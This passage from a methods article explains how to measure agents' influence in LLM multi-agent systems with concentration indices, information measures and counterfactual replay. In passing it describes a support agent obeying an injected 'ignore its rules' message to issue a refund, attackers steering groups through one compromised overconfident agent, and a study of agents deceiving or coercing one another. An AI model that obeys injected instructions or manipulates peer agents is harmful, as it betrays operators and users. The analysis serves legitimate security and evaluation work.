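Bause and colleagues found that influence weights varied widely from one question to another, so averaging them can hide dominance on individual questions. If five agents each dictate the answers to a different fifth of the questions, the HHI of the average weights is 0.2, even though the HHI on every question is 1.

The two figures are related by a formula:

Average HHI per question = HHI of average weights + sum of the variances of the agents' weights across questions

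In the example, each agent's weight is 1 on a fifth of the questions and 0 on the rest, so its variance is 0.16. The formula gives 0.2 + 5 × 0.16 = 1. The figures agree only if each agent's weight stays the same from question to question.

The average HHI per question shows how many judgements go into a typical answer, while the HHI of the average weights shows whether the same agents dominate across questions.

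How much an attacker could gain by taking over one agent depends on what gives an agent influence, which neither figure measures. If the topic determines which agent dictates the answer, the attacker controls a fifth of the answers. But if influence goes to the most confident agent, the attacker can make the compromised agent claim near-certainty on every question, and might then control nearly all the answers.

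### Agents that act in sequence

Averaging models do not apply when each agent makes a single, final choice. In that case, an analyst can measure how well the choices of early agents predict those of later agents.

Hashemi and colleagues based their song experiment on Music Lab, a study in which people chose songs in parallel online markets. For each model, they ran eight groups that saw the recommendation counts and eight more that saw the counts in a sorted list. Another group of 1,440 agents saw no counts, and its choices measured each song's independent appeal.

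To measure early influence, the researchers took each song's share of the first 30 agents' recommendations and correlated it with the song's share among all later agents. They compared this with the correlation between a song's popularity and its independent appeal. The averages below are across models:

| | No counts | Counts shown | Counts shown and list sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of song shares | 0.446 | 0.706 | 0.794 |
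| Correlation with the first 30 agents' choices | – | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Correlation with independent appeal | – | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Models in which the first 30 predicted better | – | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |

All agents in a group ran on the same model, so early and late agents would probably have made similar choices even without influencing one another. But if shared preferences were the only cause, the choices of 30 agents should predict later choices less well than the choices of 1,440 agents do. The two correlations differed most for Gemma 3 4B with the sorted list, where later choices had a correlation of 0.998 with the first 30 agents' choices and 0.118 with independent appeal.

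The Gini coefficient of the songs measures this early influence poorly. When GPT-5 nano's agents saw the counts in an unsorted list, the coefficient did not rise, yet the first 30 agents still predicted later choices much better than independent appeal did (0.844 against 0.533). With GPT-5, the coefficient rose, but independent appeal predicted later choices better than the first 30 agents did (0.885 against 0.823).

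Two groups can also have the same Gini coefficient but different top songs, so the researchers measured how much each song's share varied between groups that ran on the same model. This variation was much larger when agents could see the counts, as would happen if chance differences among early choices grew over time.

People in the original study depended less on early choices when they saw counts in an unsorted layout. Later choices had a correlation of 0.316 with the first 30 participants' choices and 0.740 with independent appeal. With a sorted list, early choices were the better predictor for people too. In 15 of the 16 human groups, popularity moved closer to independent appeal in the second half of the experiment, while the AI groups showed no consistent correction. The comparison is rough because the human study used different songs and asked people to download them rather than recommend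 them.

Tracing the choices would give each agent an influence share, which a correlation does not. Suppose 30 agents choose independently and each of the next 690 copies a randomly selected earlier choice. Every choice then traces back to one of the first 30 agents, and an agent's score is the number of choices that trace back to it. Luck makes the scores uneven, and the HHI averages about 0.06, the same as if about 16 of the 720 agents shared all the influence equally. The songs' Gini coefficient could be high or low, depending on whether the first 30 agents chose the same songs. In real logs, it is usually unclear which agents copied and which would have made the same choice anyway.

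### Accepted proposals

When agents plan work together, an analyst can score each agent by how often the others follow its proposals. Ji, Chen and colleagues did this in *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (2026), which simulated a rural society of 18 agents over 30 rounds. Agents could propose how others should divide their labour among three goods. The researchers measured an agent's "decision authority" by how closely the others' final choices matched its proposals.

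Agents that made proposals to more of the other agents had higher authority scores, with regression coefficients of 0.820 and 0.780 in the two versions of the simulation. The complexity of their speeches made almost no difference (0.046 and −0.005). This suggests that making specific proposals gives an agent more influence than speaking elaborately. However, the score somewhat favours frequent proposers, because an agent that proposes nothing automatically gets zero. The published formula has no upper limit, although Ji and colleagues describe the score as approaching 1 as proposals and choices converge.

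The number of accepted proposals is more useful than the acceptance rate for calculating influence shares. If the decisions are equally important, an agent with 20 of its 50 proposals accepted has had more influence than one with 5 of 5 accepted. The acceptance rate is a better measure of how persuasive an agent's typical proposal is.

A later choice may also match a proposal because the proposer correctly predicted it. The agents in this simulation soon settled into stable specialisms, so an agent could have seemed authoritative by telling others to do what they were about to do anyway. The analyst needs to know how often those agents would have made the same choice without the proposal, which requires running the system again without it.

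## Testing influence by intervention

A log contains only the run that happened, so an analyst can't tell from it whether an agent persuaded the others or only predicted what they would do. The analyst can find out by intervention, which means changing or removing what one agent does, rerunning the system and comparing the outcomes.

### Prediction without influence

Suppose one owner runs two agents, S and T, and gives both the same hidden prompt, a list of yes-or-no positions that the owner chose by flipping coins. S posts one position a day. T works through the same list a day behind, and neither reads the other's posts. Each of S's posts perfectly predicts T's post the next day, but deleting S would not change what T writes.

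Transfer entropy is a common measure of this kind of prediction. It is the amount by which S's past posts reduce the uncertainty about T's next post, for an analyst who already knows T's own past posts:

Transfer entropy from S to T = H(T's next post | T's past) − H(T's next post | T's past and S's past)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit. T's past posts don't help predict its next one, so the first term is 1. S's posts predict it exactly, so the second term is 0. The transfer entropy from S to T is 1 bit per post, the highest possible value for a yes-or-no post, and from T to S it is 0. The apparent direction comes entirely from the one-day delay, but anyone who read transfer entropy as influence would conclude that S controls what T posts.

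*Information Flows?* (James, Barnett and Crutchfield, 2015) shows that transfer entropy can also miss influence. In one of its examples, two processes produce coin flips and a third records, one step later, whether the two coins differed. The first two processes together completely determine the record, but the transfer entropy from each is 0 because one coin alone gives no information about whether the two differ. A refinement called causation entropy also takes the other coin into account and gives 1 bit from each process, for a total of 2 bits, although the record contains only 1.

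*Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (Goodall, Luppi and Mediano, 2026) adapts transfer entropy to ordinary conversation. The method uses a language model to estimate how probable each message is, first given the earlier conversation and then with one speaker's messages hidden. The difference between the two estimates is that speaker's score. In 300 conversations in which one person asked another to donate to charity, the average score was 1.70 bits per token (a word or part of a word) from the persuader to the other person and 0.05 in the other direction.

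The persuaders' messages clearly made the replies easier to predict. But a direct question also makes its answer easier to predict, whether or not it persuades anyone. The researchers also found the donation data unsuitable for correlating with the scores. The method hides messages from the analyst's model, not from the person who replied, so it still measures prediction. Goodall and colleagues say a causal reading requires, among other things, that no hidden factor, such as a shared context, influences both speakers. Agents that share a system prompt often violate that condition.

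### What information decomposition can establish

Partial information decomposition divides prediction into finer parts. For two agents and an outcome, it splits the information that the agents' behaviour carries about the outcome into four:

- redundant information, which either agent's behaviour provides
- information unique to the first agent
- information unique to the second agent
- synergistic information, which appears only when the analyst looks at both agents together

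In the two-coin example, the whole bit is synergistic. James and colleagues explain that transfer entropy combines unique and synergistic information, and suggest that the unique part might be a viable measure of flow if researchers could measure it accurately. Even an accurate measure of the unique part would not help with S and T. S's past posts carry information about T's next post that T's own past posts lack, so the decomposition would count the whole bit as unique to S.

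*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applied the decomposition to groups of ten agents that could not communicate. Each agent guessed a whole number, and the group tried to make its guesses add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learned only whether the total was too high or too low. Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts: plain instructions, instructions with a persona for each agent, and personas plus advice to think about what other agents might do.

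Riedl found synergy with all three prompts, but only by pooling the groups. In one of the main tests, about 3.5% of individual groups had a significant result at the 5% level, no more than expected by chance. The guesses of three agents taken together helped predict the group's next error only when the prompt advised agents to think about others. The groups' success rates did not differ significantly between prompts.

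Riedl assigned the prompts at random, so the study can establish that a prompt changes how a group coordinates. It can't identify an influential agent, and Riedl claims no causal direction beyond the order of events. Every agent reacted to the same feedback, much as S and T follow the same list. Each guess affected the total and so the next round's feedback, but finding out whose guesses mattered most would require changing one agent's guesses and replaying the rest of the game.

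A later paper, *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026), recommends the approach for AI systems in general and sets out its limits. The results depend on what the analyst counts as a part, which outcome and timescale they choose, and how they define redundancy. The analyst has to supply this definition because the two-agent decomposition has four unknowns and only three equations. The full decomposition is intractable for six or more variables, so studies of larger groups look at pairs or triples. Riedl and Rosas also rank detecting synergy below identifying its cause.

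### Changing one agent and rerunning the rest

An early way to measure influence by intervention comes from reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error to earn rewards. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) gave agents a bonus for influencing one another. At each step, the method estimates how another agent's next action would have changed if the first agent had acted differently.

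Take a scout and a gatherer. The scout's influence is the gap between the gatherer's probabilities given what the scout actually did and its average probabilities over everything the scout might have done:

Influence = sum over the gatherer's actions a of p(a | scout's action) × log₂[p(a | scout's action) / p(a)]

Here p(a) is the average probability of action a. Suppose the scout moves or stays with equal probability, and the gatherer goes left 90% of the time if the scout moves and 10% if it stays, so the gatherer goes left 50% of the time on average. When the scout moves, its influence on the gatherer is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), or 0.53 bits.

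In one of the two games tested, an agent trained with the bonus learned to move only when it was heading for an apple. Its movements then signaled to other agents that there were apples they could not see. In both games, groups with the bonus earned more in total than groups without it.

The calculation keeps the other agent's situation fixed and changes only the action, so a shared prompt does not count as influence. S would score 0, because nothing S could have posted would change T's probabilities. But an agent can have influence and still score 0, because the average score equals the mutual information between the agents' actions, which is 0 if one of them never varies. For example, a scout that always moves would score 0 even if the gatherer would go the other way if the scout stopped.

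The score also covers only the other agent's next action. To measure influence on a group's final outcome, the analyst has to run the rest of the process too:

1. Choose an agent, a step and an outcome score, such as 1 if a proposal passes and 0 if it fails.
2. Restore the system to its exact state just before that step.
3. Replace what the agent did with silence, a fresh answer from the same model, or the answer of a different model.
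4. Let every agent respond again from that point to the end, and repeat this many times.
5. Do the same number of reruns with the agent's original action in place, and compare the two distributions of outcomes.

The committee of five shows why the fourth step matters. Suppose all five agents vote yes. If the analyst changes only A's vote to no, B, C, D and E still have a combined weight of 5, which is enough to pass the proposal, so A appears to have had no effect. But A also argued for the proposal before the vote. If the analyst also deletes A's messages and reruns the discussion, D and E might vote no, leaving B and C with a combined weight of 3, which is too little to pass the proposal. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that changing an action changes the history on which later decisions depend.

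Control runs matter just as much, because agents change their answers even when nobody tries to persuade them. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) compared debates among three copies of a model with a control in which each agent reconsidered the same question for the same number of rounds without seeing the others' answers. When an agent was about to change its answer, the researchers made it respond right after reading the round's message, before it wrote any reasoning.

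| Model | Changes already settled in debate | Changes already settled in the control |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% |

Many of the changes in debate therefore seem to come from reading the peers' messages, with the written reasoning added afterwards. Debate also made unanimous wrong answers 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common than in the control. These figures measure the influence of communication as a whole. Measuring one agent's influence would require a run that removes only that agent's messages.

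### Finding the step that settled the outcome

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) turns this procedure into a tool for analyzing runs that ended badly. In its example, a customer-support agent receives a message telling it to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent finds the order, decides to grant the refund, issues it and sends a confirmation. The step that issues the refund appears to be the cause, but it only carries out the decision made in the step before. Language models that try to identify the faulty step by reading a transcript reach an accuracy of at most about 14% on Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs.

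The tool lets the analyst intervene at a given step in five ways: redraw the action from the same model in the same situation, force a particular action, change the result of a tool call, edit the history, or swap the model from that step onwards. Shah bases the scores on redrawing.

Redrawing an early step also reruns every later step, so the measured effect of the early step can include theirs. Suppose a run has three steps and only the second affects the outcome, making the run fail 30% of the time. The recorded run failed. Redrawing step 2 cuts the failure rate from 100% to 30%. Redrawing step 1 does the same, because step 2 is redrawn too, so the two steps appear equally influential even though step 1 is irrelevant. Redrawing step 3 changes nothing.

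Shah's solution is to pick the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. In the example this is step 2, the last point at which a new decision could still have saved the run. The method found the decisive step in a synthetic system where Shah had planted it.

This rule identifies only one step, so it can't divide responsibility when two steps cause a failure together. Shah uses the Shapley value for those cases. The calculation starts with every step redrawn and restores the recorded steps one at a time. A step's Shapley value is the average increase in the failure rate from restoring that step, taken over all possible orders of restoration. The Shapley–Shubik index applies the same averaging to a voting rule.

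Shah tested this on a system that fails only if two particular steps both go wrong. The estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for those steps and about 0 for a third, irrelevant one. They added up to 0.909, against an exact total of 0.91. That total implies that each of the two steps goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn, which is enough to check the estimates by hand:

| Steps kept as recorded | Failure rate |
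|---|---|
| Neither | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 |
| One of the two | 0.30 |
| Both | 1.00 |

Restoring either step before the other raises the failure rate by 0.21, and restoring it after the other raises the rate by 0.70, so each step's average effect is 0.455. The simpler method, which redraws everything from one step onwards, would give effects of 0.91 and 0.70. These add up to 1.61, well above the total effect of 0.91. The latest-step rule would attribute the failure to the second step alone.

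Shah's tests concern steps within one agent's run, but the same calculation works for a team if the analyst treats each agent's steps as one block. The tests with known answers used small artificial systems, so the method's accuracy on real teams has not yet been shown.

### Redundant agents and agents with a veto

The leave-one-out effect is the change in the outcome when the analyst removes one agent and keeps all the others. It takes little computation and is easy to explain, but it fails when agents can substitute for one another.

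Suppose two agents, U and W, both say yes, the system's output is yes, and a missing agent counts as a no. If one yes is enough, removing either agent leaves the output unchanged. Both leave-one-out effects are 0, and the influence shares are undefined because the total is 0. If the output requires both to say yes, removing either agent changes it. Both effects are 1, so they add up to 2 for a single output.

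With two agents, the Shapley value is the average of what an agent adds on its own and what it adds when the other is already there:

| Rule | Effect when added alone | Leave-one-out effect | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One yes is enough | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Both must say yes | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The Shapley value replaces the undefined shares with defined ones but, like the voting indices, is the same for both rules. An attacker who silences one agent has no effect on the redundant pair's decisions but blocks every decision of the pair with vetoes. Reporting the first two columns alongside the Shapley value shows this difference.

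Information decomposition doesn't distinguish the rules either. If both agents answer by independent coin flips, each answer carries 0.31 bits about the output under either rule, and the two answers together carry 0.81 bits. One common definition sets redundant information equal to the smaller of the two agents' individual amounts. By that definition, both systems have 0.31 bits of redundant information, 0.50 bits of synergistic information and no unique information. Two agents that can fully replace each other therefore have more synergy than redundancy under this definition.

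In larger groups, removing one agent can fail to reveal a dominant model's influence because other agents run on the same model. In the label game that Minegishi and colleagues ran, removing one of the eight agents on the strongest model would presumably leave seven others to push the same label. The researchers instead gave all of each model's agents the same starting label. When all the agents ran on one model and started with empty memories, chance decided which label won. In mixed groups with two labels, the larger model's label won 67% of runs for GPT-5 and Gemma 4 and 83% for Qwen 3.5. An analyst who suspects that several agents are interchangeable should likewise remove or change them all together.

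### Choosing the replacement

A third rule for U and W shows that the result of an intervention can depend heavily on what replaces an agent. Under this rule, the output is yes if their answers differ and no otherwise. If each agent answers by flipping a coin, neither answer alone gives any information about the output, yet changing either answer always changes the output.

Suppose that in the recorded run U says yes and W says no, so the output is yes. The scores below measure how far each agent's recorded answer supports that output:

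| Replacement for an agent's answer | Leave-one-out effects of U and W | Shapley values of U and W |
|---|---|---|
| Always no | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| The opposite answer | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| A coin flip | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

The same system appears to have one influential agent, two or none. The second row has zeros because Shapley values add up to the difference in output between keeping every answer and replacing every answer. If both agents switch to the opposite answer, their answers still differ, so the output stays the same.

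The choice of replacement matters in real systems too. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026), a study of agents that pass each other internal representations instead of text, distinguishes between replacing a message with nothing and replacing it with a message from a different test question. Suppose a team scores 80% with the right messages, 76% with messages from other questions and 70% with none. Removing the messages lowers the score by 10 points, but 6 of those points come from having any message at all, and only 4 from what the message contains about the question.

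Batra and colleagues found something similar when they replaced an agent's own reasoning before forcing it to answer. On Qwen3.5-9B, neutral filler barely changed the gap between debate and the control, but reasoning the model had written for an unrelated question shrank the gap from 43.0 percentage points to 4.6.

Each kind of replacement answers a different question:

| Replacement | What the effect measures | Main weakness |
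|---|---|---|
| Silence | The difference the agent's presence makes | The others may fail only because they expected an input |
| A fresh answer from the same model | Whether this particular answer mattered | An agent that always answers the same way scores 0 |
| A different model's answer | What the agent adds over a substitute | A better substitute lowers the score |
| A deliberately harmful answer | What an attacker could do through the agent | The result depends on the attack |

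*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) proposes, but does not yet test, a way to rerun a team with some agents missing. The analyst replays the original run until a missing agent's first turn. From then on, the remaining agents write new messages, while the missing ones either do nothing or are replaced by a fixed reference model. The proposal treats the agents' Shapley values as adding up to the team's score, which is correct only if a team made up entirely of replacements scores 0. If the full team scores 0.9 and a team of reference models scores 0.6, the values add up to 0.3. An agent's value can also be negative, which makes the resulting shares unsuitable for a concentration index.

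### Randomness and cost

Rerunning a language model on the same input can produce a different answer. Shah notes that commercially hosted models vary even at temperature 0, which is supposed to remove randomness, partly because the way the provider groups requests affects the models' calculations. A model on a local machine produced identical output on each run when it handled one request at a time with a fixed random seed. In most other cases, the analyst has to estimate an intervention's effect from many runs.

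Small effects take many runs to measure. If a group succeeds about half the time, 20 runs with an agent's original action and 20 with a replacement action give a 95% confidence interval of roughly ±31 percentage points for the difference. Narrowing it to ±5 points takes about 770 runs of each kind.

Noise can also make influence look concentrated when it isn't. Suppose five agents have no influence at all, and the analyst calculates shares from the sizes of their estimated effects, ignoring the signs. If the errors are independent and equally large, the HHI will be about 0.3 on average, as if a few agents mattered more than the rest. Extra runs shrink the estimated effects but don't change this figure, because shares depend only on the effects' relative sizes. An analyst can reduce this risk by checking that at least some effects are clearly different from zero before turning them into shares.

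Larger groups require more runs. For ten agents, leave-one-out needs 11 versions of the group, which are the full group and ten versions with one agent missing. An exact Shapley calculation needs all 1,024 possible subsets. At 50 runs per version, leave-one-out takes 550 runs and the exact Shapley calculation takes 51,200.

Sampling random orders takes less work than testing every subset. Shah pairs each order with its reverse, so that a step restored early in one is restored late in the other. This gives the exact answer for a redundant pair, because the step restored first gets all the credit and each step comes first in one of the two orders. The tool also reruns a subset each time it comes up, because reusing an earlier result would make the estimates look more certain than they are.

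In their survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, Liu and Li (2026) rank replay as stronger causal evidence than tracing where information came from, and tracing as stronger than indirect signs such as progress towards a goal. But they point out that hidden state, irreversible operations and changing outside services limit what an analyst can rerun. If an agent has already moved money or deleted a file, restoring the conversation's text does not undo that action. Shah's demonstrations avoid this problem by using simulated tools.

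### Estimating credit from a single run

*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) calculates Shapley-style credit from one transcript, without reruns. A language model traces each point that earned marks in the final answer back through the messages it came from. The method then finds every minimal set of agents whose messages were enough to support the point, and divides the marks among those agents.

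In one example, agent B finds a key piece of evidence, C rewrites it, and E writes the final point directly from B's version. The transcript may suggest two sets of supporters: B and E, or B, C and E. The method drops the larger set because it contains the smaller one, so B and E each get half the credit and C gets none.

If two agents could each have supported the point alone, the method writes the point's value as:

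Value = u + w − uw

Here u is 1 if agent U takes part and 0 if it does not, and w is defined the same way for agent W. Each agent gets all of its own term and half of the joint term, which gives 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. This is each agent's Shapley value in the redundant pair, and calculating it this way requires no reruns.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on 50 medical questions that a team of three agents answered. The exhaustive calculation runs all seven non-empty subsets of the team, and the new method needs one run, so it makes 85.7% fewer calls to a language model (13.7 per question instead of 95.9). The accuracy figures below are Kendall correlations with the exhaustive ranking of the agents, where 1 means that two rankings agree completely:

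| Method | Calls per question | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All seven subsets | 95.9 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out | 54.8 | 0.575 |
| A language model's overall judgement | 13.7 | 0.479 |
| Jiang and colleagues' method | 13.7 | 0.814 |

The test favoured the method because the agents worked on separate parts of each question without interacting, so its results should match the ordinary Shapley value. The researchers also left out marking criteria on which the automated judge contradicted itself. Even so, one recurring error was to miss that either of two routes could have led to a point. A transcript shows which contribution the final answer used, so an unneeded backup is easy to overlook.

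More complicated teams had no exact credit to compare with, so Jiang and colleagues inserted false statements into one agent's output at a time and measured how far the team's score fell. Across four kinds of task, the ranking of agents by credit had an average correlation with the ranking by damage of 0.868 when the false statements were medium or strong, and 0.612 when they were weak. The correlation with the damage from removing agents was 0.810.

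The exceptions included agents that contributed little content but could make the whole system fail when corrupted. An agent that only chooses which draft to send on could be one of them. It would earn little credit in a normal run, because the other agents wrote everything in the final answer. A concentration index based on that credit would show influence spread among the writers, even though an attacker would do better to corrupt the agent that chooses among their drafts.

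## Choosing a measure, testing it and reporting the result

An analyst who calculates every measure and reports the most striking one can make almost any group look dominated or balanced. It is safer to make the choices in a fixed order, before seeing the results:

1. State the outcome and the period, such as which proposals passed in March.
2. Fix the unit: running instances, models, operators or developers.
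3. Pick the score that matches the question.
4. Pick the index, such as the effective number for the size of the group in practice or the top-k share for its exposure to attack.
5. Calculate a baseline, which is the figure the same method gives when no agent dominates.
6. Report the uncertainty.

The unit should be chosen before the score because grouping agents changes what the score describes. Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensions of Power*, a guide to using power indices to explain AI systems, warn that scores from different groupings are not comparable. One index they cover, the Owen value, accounts for both groups and individual agents by dividing power among the groups first and then among each group's members. Suppose C, D and E on the committee of five (weights 4, 2, 1, 1 and 1, quota 5) have the same owner. A, B and the owner then get a third of the power each, and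 C, D and E get a ninth each. The ordinary Shapley–Shubik index, which ignores the shared owner, gives A 0.6 and every other agent 0.1.

Which score to use depends on what the analyst will do with the answer. Suppose a system of three agents works only if the first agent acts alone or the other two act together without it. The system fails with all three present, and removing the first agent would fix it. Yet all three Shapley values are 0, because each agent's good and bad effects on different teams cancel out. Naudot and colleagues point out that only the leave-one-out effect is guaranteed to match the result of removing an agent from the full group. It is therefore the better score for deciding whether to remove an agent, while the Shapley value is better for describing how an agent contributes across many possible teams.

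### Scores for four kinds of group

The absolute Banzhaf measure is the natural choice for a committee that votes on finished proposals, with agents that always vote alike counted as one voter. The analyst should also check who votes. *Voting-Bloc Entropy* (Fábrega, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studies organisations whose members vote with crypto tokens. In one of its examples, only half of all tokens take part in a vote. A few large holders have 12.6% of all tokens, and the other voters favour the proposal by two to one. The large holders can still defeat it by voting no, with 25.1% of all tokens against and 24.9% in favour.

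For a debate, the best starting point is to fit each agent's influence weight over the rounds that took place, separately for each question. The analyst also needs a control in which the agents reconsider alone.

In an orchestrated workflow, a planner hands out tasks and other agents write, check and select. There is often no vote or shared opinion to track, so interventions are the best way to measure influence in it. *Counterfactual-based Agent Influence Ranker for Agentic AI Workflows* (2025) notes that overestimating an agent's influence can lead to unnecessary safeguards and delays, while underestimating it can make the system less safe.

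Outsiders studying an open platform usually have only activity and attention counts. The most useful are the number of different agents that reply to each agent and the share of replies that agree, both combined by owner where the owner is known. These measure attention and should be reported as such. The platform's operator can also test influence by hiding a random selection of an agent's posts from some readers and comparing what they do with what readers who could see the posts do.

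### What each measure detects

The table assumes the usual form of each measure: separate accounts count as separate agents, power indices use the formal voting rule, influence weights come from one question at a time, and interventions change one agent on one question at a time. "Missed" means the results show no sign of the problem, and "misread" means they suggest something false.

| Problem | Activity and attention counts | Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik | Influence weights | Interventions |
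|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden common controller | Misread | Misread | Misread | Missed |
| Agenda setter | Missed | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| Redundant pair | Missed | Detected | Misread | Missed |
| Dictator who changes by question | Missed | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| Early mover | Missed | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| Much-answered agent nobody follows | Misread | Missed | Detected | Detected |

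The entries for the redundant pair depend on the details. Power indices show that both agents have power, but not that either can act alone. Influence weights are misleading for this pair because the agents always say the same thing, so the fitted model can give all the weight to either one. Interventions would detect the pair if the analyst removed both agents together.

No measure in the table detects a hidden controller. Fábrega and colleagues address this by grouping voters whose interests align and measuring how evenly tokens are spread over the groups. They prove that an owner who splits tokens among new accounts doesn't change the result, provided that all of the owner's accounts have the same interests and the method identifies those interests as the same. In practice, the researchers have to infer interests from evidence such as past votes, so they can mistakenly group independent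 voters who happen to agree.

### Baselines

Chance alone usually gives equally influential agents unequal scores. Suppose 20 agents send 100 messages in total, and each message is equally likely to come from any of them. The Gini coefficient will average about 0.24 and the effective number about 17. A measured coefficient of 0.25 in this group would therefore not be evidence that any agent dominates.

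In their song experiment, Hashemi and colleagues also measured how much song popularity differs by chance between groups of independent agents. They randomly split the 1,440 agents that had seen no recommendation counts into two halves of 720, the size of their other groups, and compared the songs' popularity in each half. Over 1,000 splits, the differences were close to zero for every model. Chance differences between independent agents therefore cannot explain the much larger differences between groups that saw the counts.

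A measure of influence over opinions needs a baseline that accounts for shared drift. *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (2026) scores each agent by how much further its neighbours move in the same direction as the agent than randomly chosen agents do. If everyone is drifting the same way, the random agents move about as far as the neighbours, and the score is close to zero. The study then checks whether some agents score consistently higher than others, which helps distinguish opinion leaders from agents that seemed influential once by luck.

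The choice of baseline runs also affects what a result means. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) tests whether one agent can persuade, deceive or coerce another, and makes two comparisons. The first is between runs in which the agent attempted influence and baseline runs in which it did not. The second measures the effect of prompting the agent to influence the other. The second is the safer basis for a causal claim because the researchers decide which runs get the prompt. In the first, the agent might attempt influence mainly when the other already seems likely to agree, which would make the attempts look more effective than they were.

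### Testing a measure on groups with a known answer

The correct ranking of members by influence is rarely known for a real group. *Counterfactual-based Agent Influence Ranker for Agentic AI Workflows* had no such ranking, so it compared its rankings with those of another method, which it treated as the closest available substitute. This check can miss errors that both methods share.

A stronger test is to build small groups in which the analyst already knows who has influence. For a measure of influence in discussions, four versions of a five-agent group would cover the main errors:

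- One agent dominates, because the program makes the other four copy its answer 80% of the time.
- No agent dominates, and all five answer independently.
- No agent dominates, but all five give similar answers because they share a prompt.
- One agent sends 80% of the messages, but the program never delivers them.

The analyst might run each version 200 times and set the threshold for "dominated" so that no more than 5% of the runs in any of the last three versions exceed it. The share of first-version runs that exceed the threshold then shows how often the measure detects a real dominant agent. Message counts would fail this test because of the fourth version. Telling an agent to dominate the discussion does not reliably create the first version, because the agent may try but fail to persuade anyone.

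The type of planted leader also matters. *Anatomy of Leadership in Collective Behaviour* (2018) describes three types in groups that move together: those whom others are wired to follow, those who know where the group should go, and those who emerge as leaders from how members interact in space. A measure that finds the first type could still miss the other two.

Planted tests also show how much data a measure needs. *Interacting Particle Systems on Networks* (2024) simulated a network of leaders and followers and tried to reconstruct it from the members' behaviour. The method identified the network accurately with 100 samples, but with 15 it could not meaningfully recover the network, although it still sorted the members into groups reliably.

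The versions without a dominant agent are just as important, because they reveal false alarms. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) tested a rule for detecting when a comparison between two AI systems depends on the mix of tasks. A simple version that ignored sampling error raised false alarms in 47 of 300 simulated cases where the comparison was stable.

### Sampling error in a live arena

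Lei and Lei (2026), in *Incentive Pathologies in a Live LLM Agent Arena*, tested the prediction that the Gini coefficient of agents' activity scores would exceed 0.7 on AITRAP, a platform the first author created. Its 22 agents had written about 96,000 linked pieces of reasoning, called nodes. The coefficient for activity scores was between 0.577 and 0.582 on three dates in October 2026, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.41 to 0.72. The coefficient for the number of nodes each agent had written was 0.745, with an interval of 0.57 to 0.84. Both intervals include 0.7, so Lei and Lei call the result inconclusive.

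The two scores measure different things. One agent had 7,782 points from 8 nodes, while another had 178 points from 3,533 nodes. AITRAP calculates the activity score after taxes, refunds and bonuses, so that score partly reflects the platform's payment rules.

The intervals are wide because there are few agents and a handful of them account for much of the total. Lei and Lei used bootstrap resampling, which repeatedly draws 22 agents at random from the original 22 and recalculates the coefficient. The same agent can appear more than once in a draw, and any given agent is absent from 36% of draws. The result can change a great deal when a very active agent is left out or included three times.

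Suppose one of 22 agents has a score of 21 and the others have 1 each. The Gini coefficient is 0.45, but its 95% bootstrap interval runs from 0 to 0.63, because the coefficient is 0 in every resample that leaves out the high-scoring agent and 0.63 in a resample that includes it three times. With 220 agents in the same proportions, the interval narrows to between 0.26 and 0.55.

Heavy tails, in which a few extreme values make up much of the total, also make concentration harder to estimate. *Gini estimation under infinite variance* (2017) shows that the usual calculation underestimates the Gini coefficient when the tail is heavy enough for the variance to be infinite. A sample often lacks the rare, highly influential agents that would raise the coefficient. Bootstrap resampling cannot correct this, because it never draws an agent more influential than the most influential one in the sample.

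*How to (Not) Estimate Gini Coefficients for Fat Tailed Variables* (Taleb, 2015) goes further and rejects comparisons between populations of different sizes. Combining two populations gives a higher coefficient than either has separately, and the effect is larger when the tail is heavier. Both works recommend estimating the shape of the tail and deriving the coefficient from that. With 22 agents, however, there are too few large values to check the assumed shape.

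Whether sampling error matters here depends on the claim. The 22 agents were all of AITRAP's active participants, so the coefficient for those dates has no sampling error. If the prediction was about AITRAP itself, it failed for activity scores. The interval is relevant to a broader claim about similar arenas with different agents, but it is rough because resampling treats the agents as independent, and they were responding to one another. When an experiment can be repeated, resampling whole runs avoids this problem.

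The interval doesn't include the uncertainty from the choice of unit. After a public disclosure, Lei and Lei also calculated the coefficient with certain seats (the platform's term for agents' places) treated as one entity, which raised it from 0.577 to 0.625. A useful report of their result might read: "On 25 October, the Gini coefficient of activity scores across AITRAP's 22 seats was 0.58, or 0.63 with the disclosed seats merged. The scores are calculated after taxes and bonuses." The report would also need to include a baseline.

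### What a coupling measure can support

Some measures describe the whole group and don't score individual agents. *The Contagion Tensor* (Liu, 2026) proposes a measure of how strongly agents' outputs are coupled. The measure sorts each agent's outputs into categories and calculates how far they are from an even spread. It then averages this distance over all agents and time steps and divides it by the average for a baseline group whose agents cannot communicate. A ratio of 1 means that the outputs are as unevenly spread as the baseline group's.

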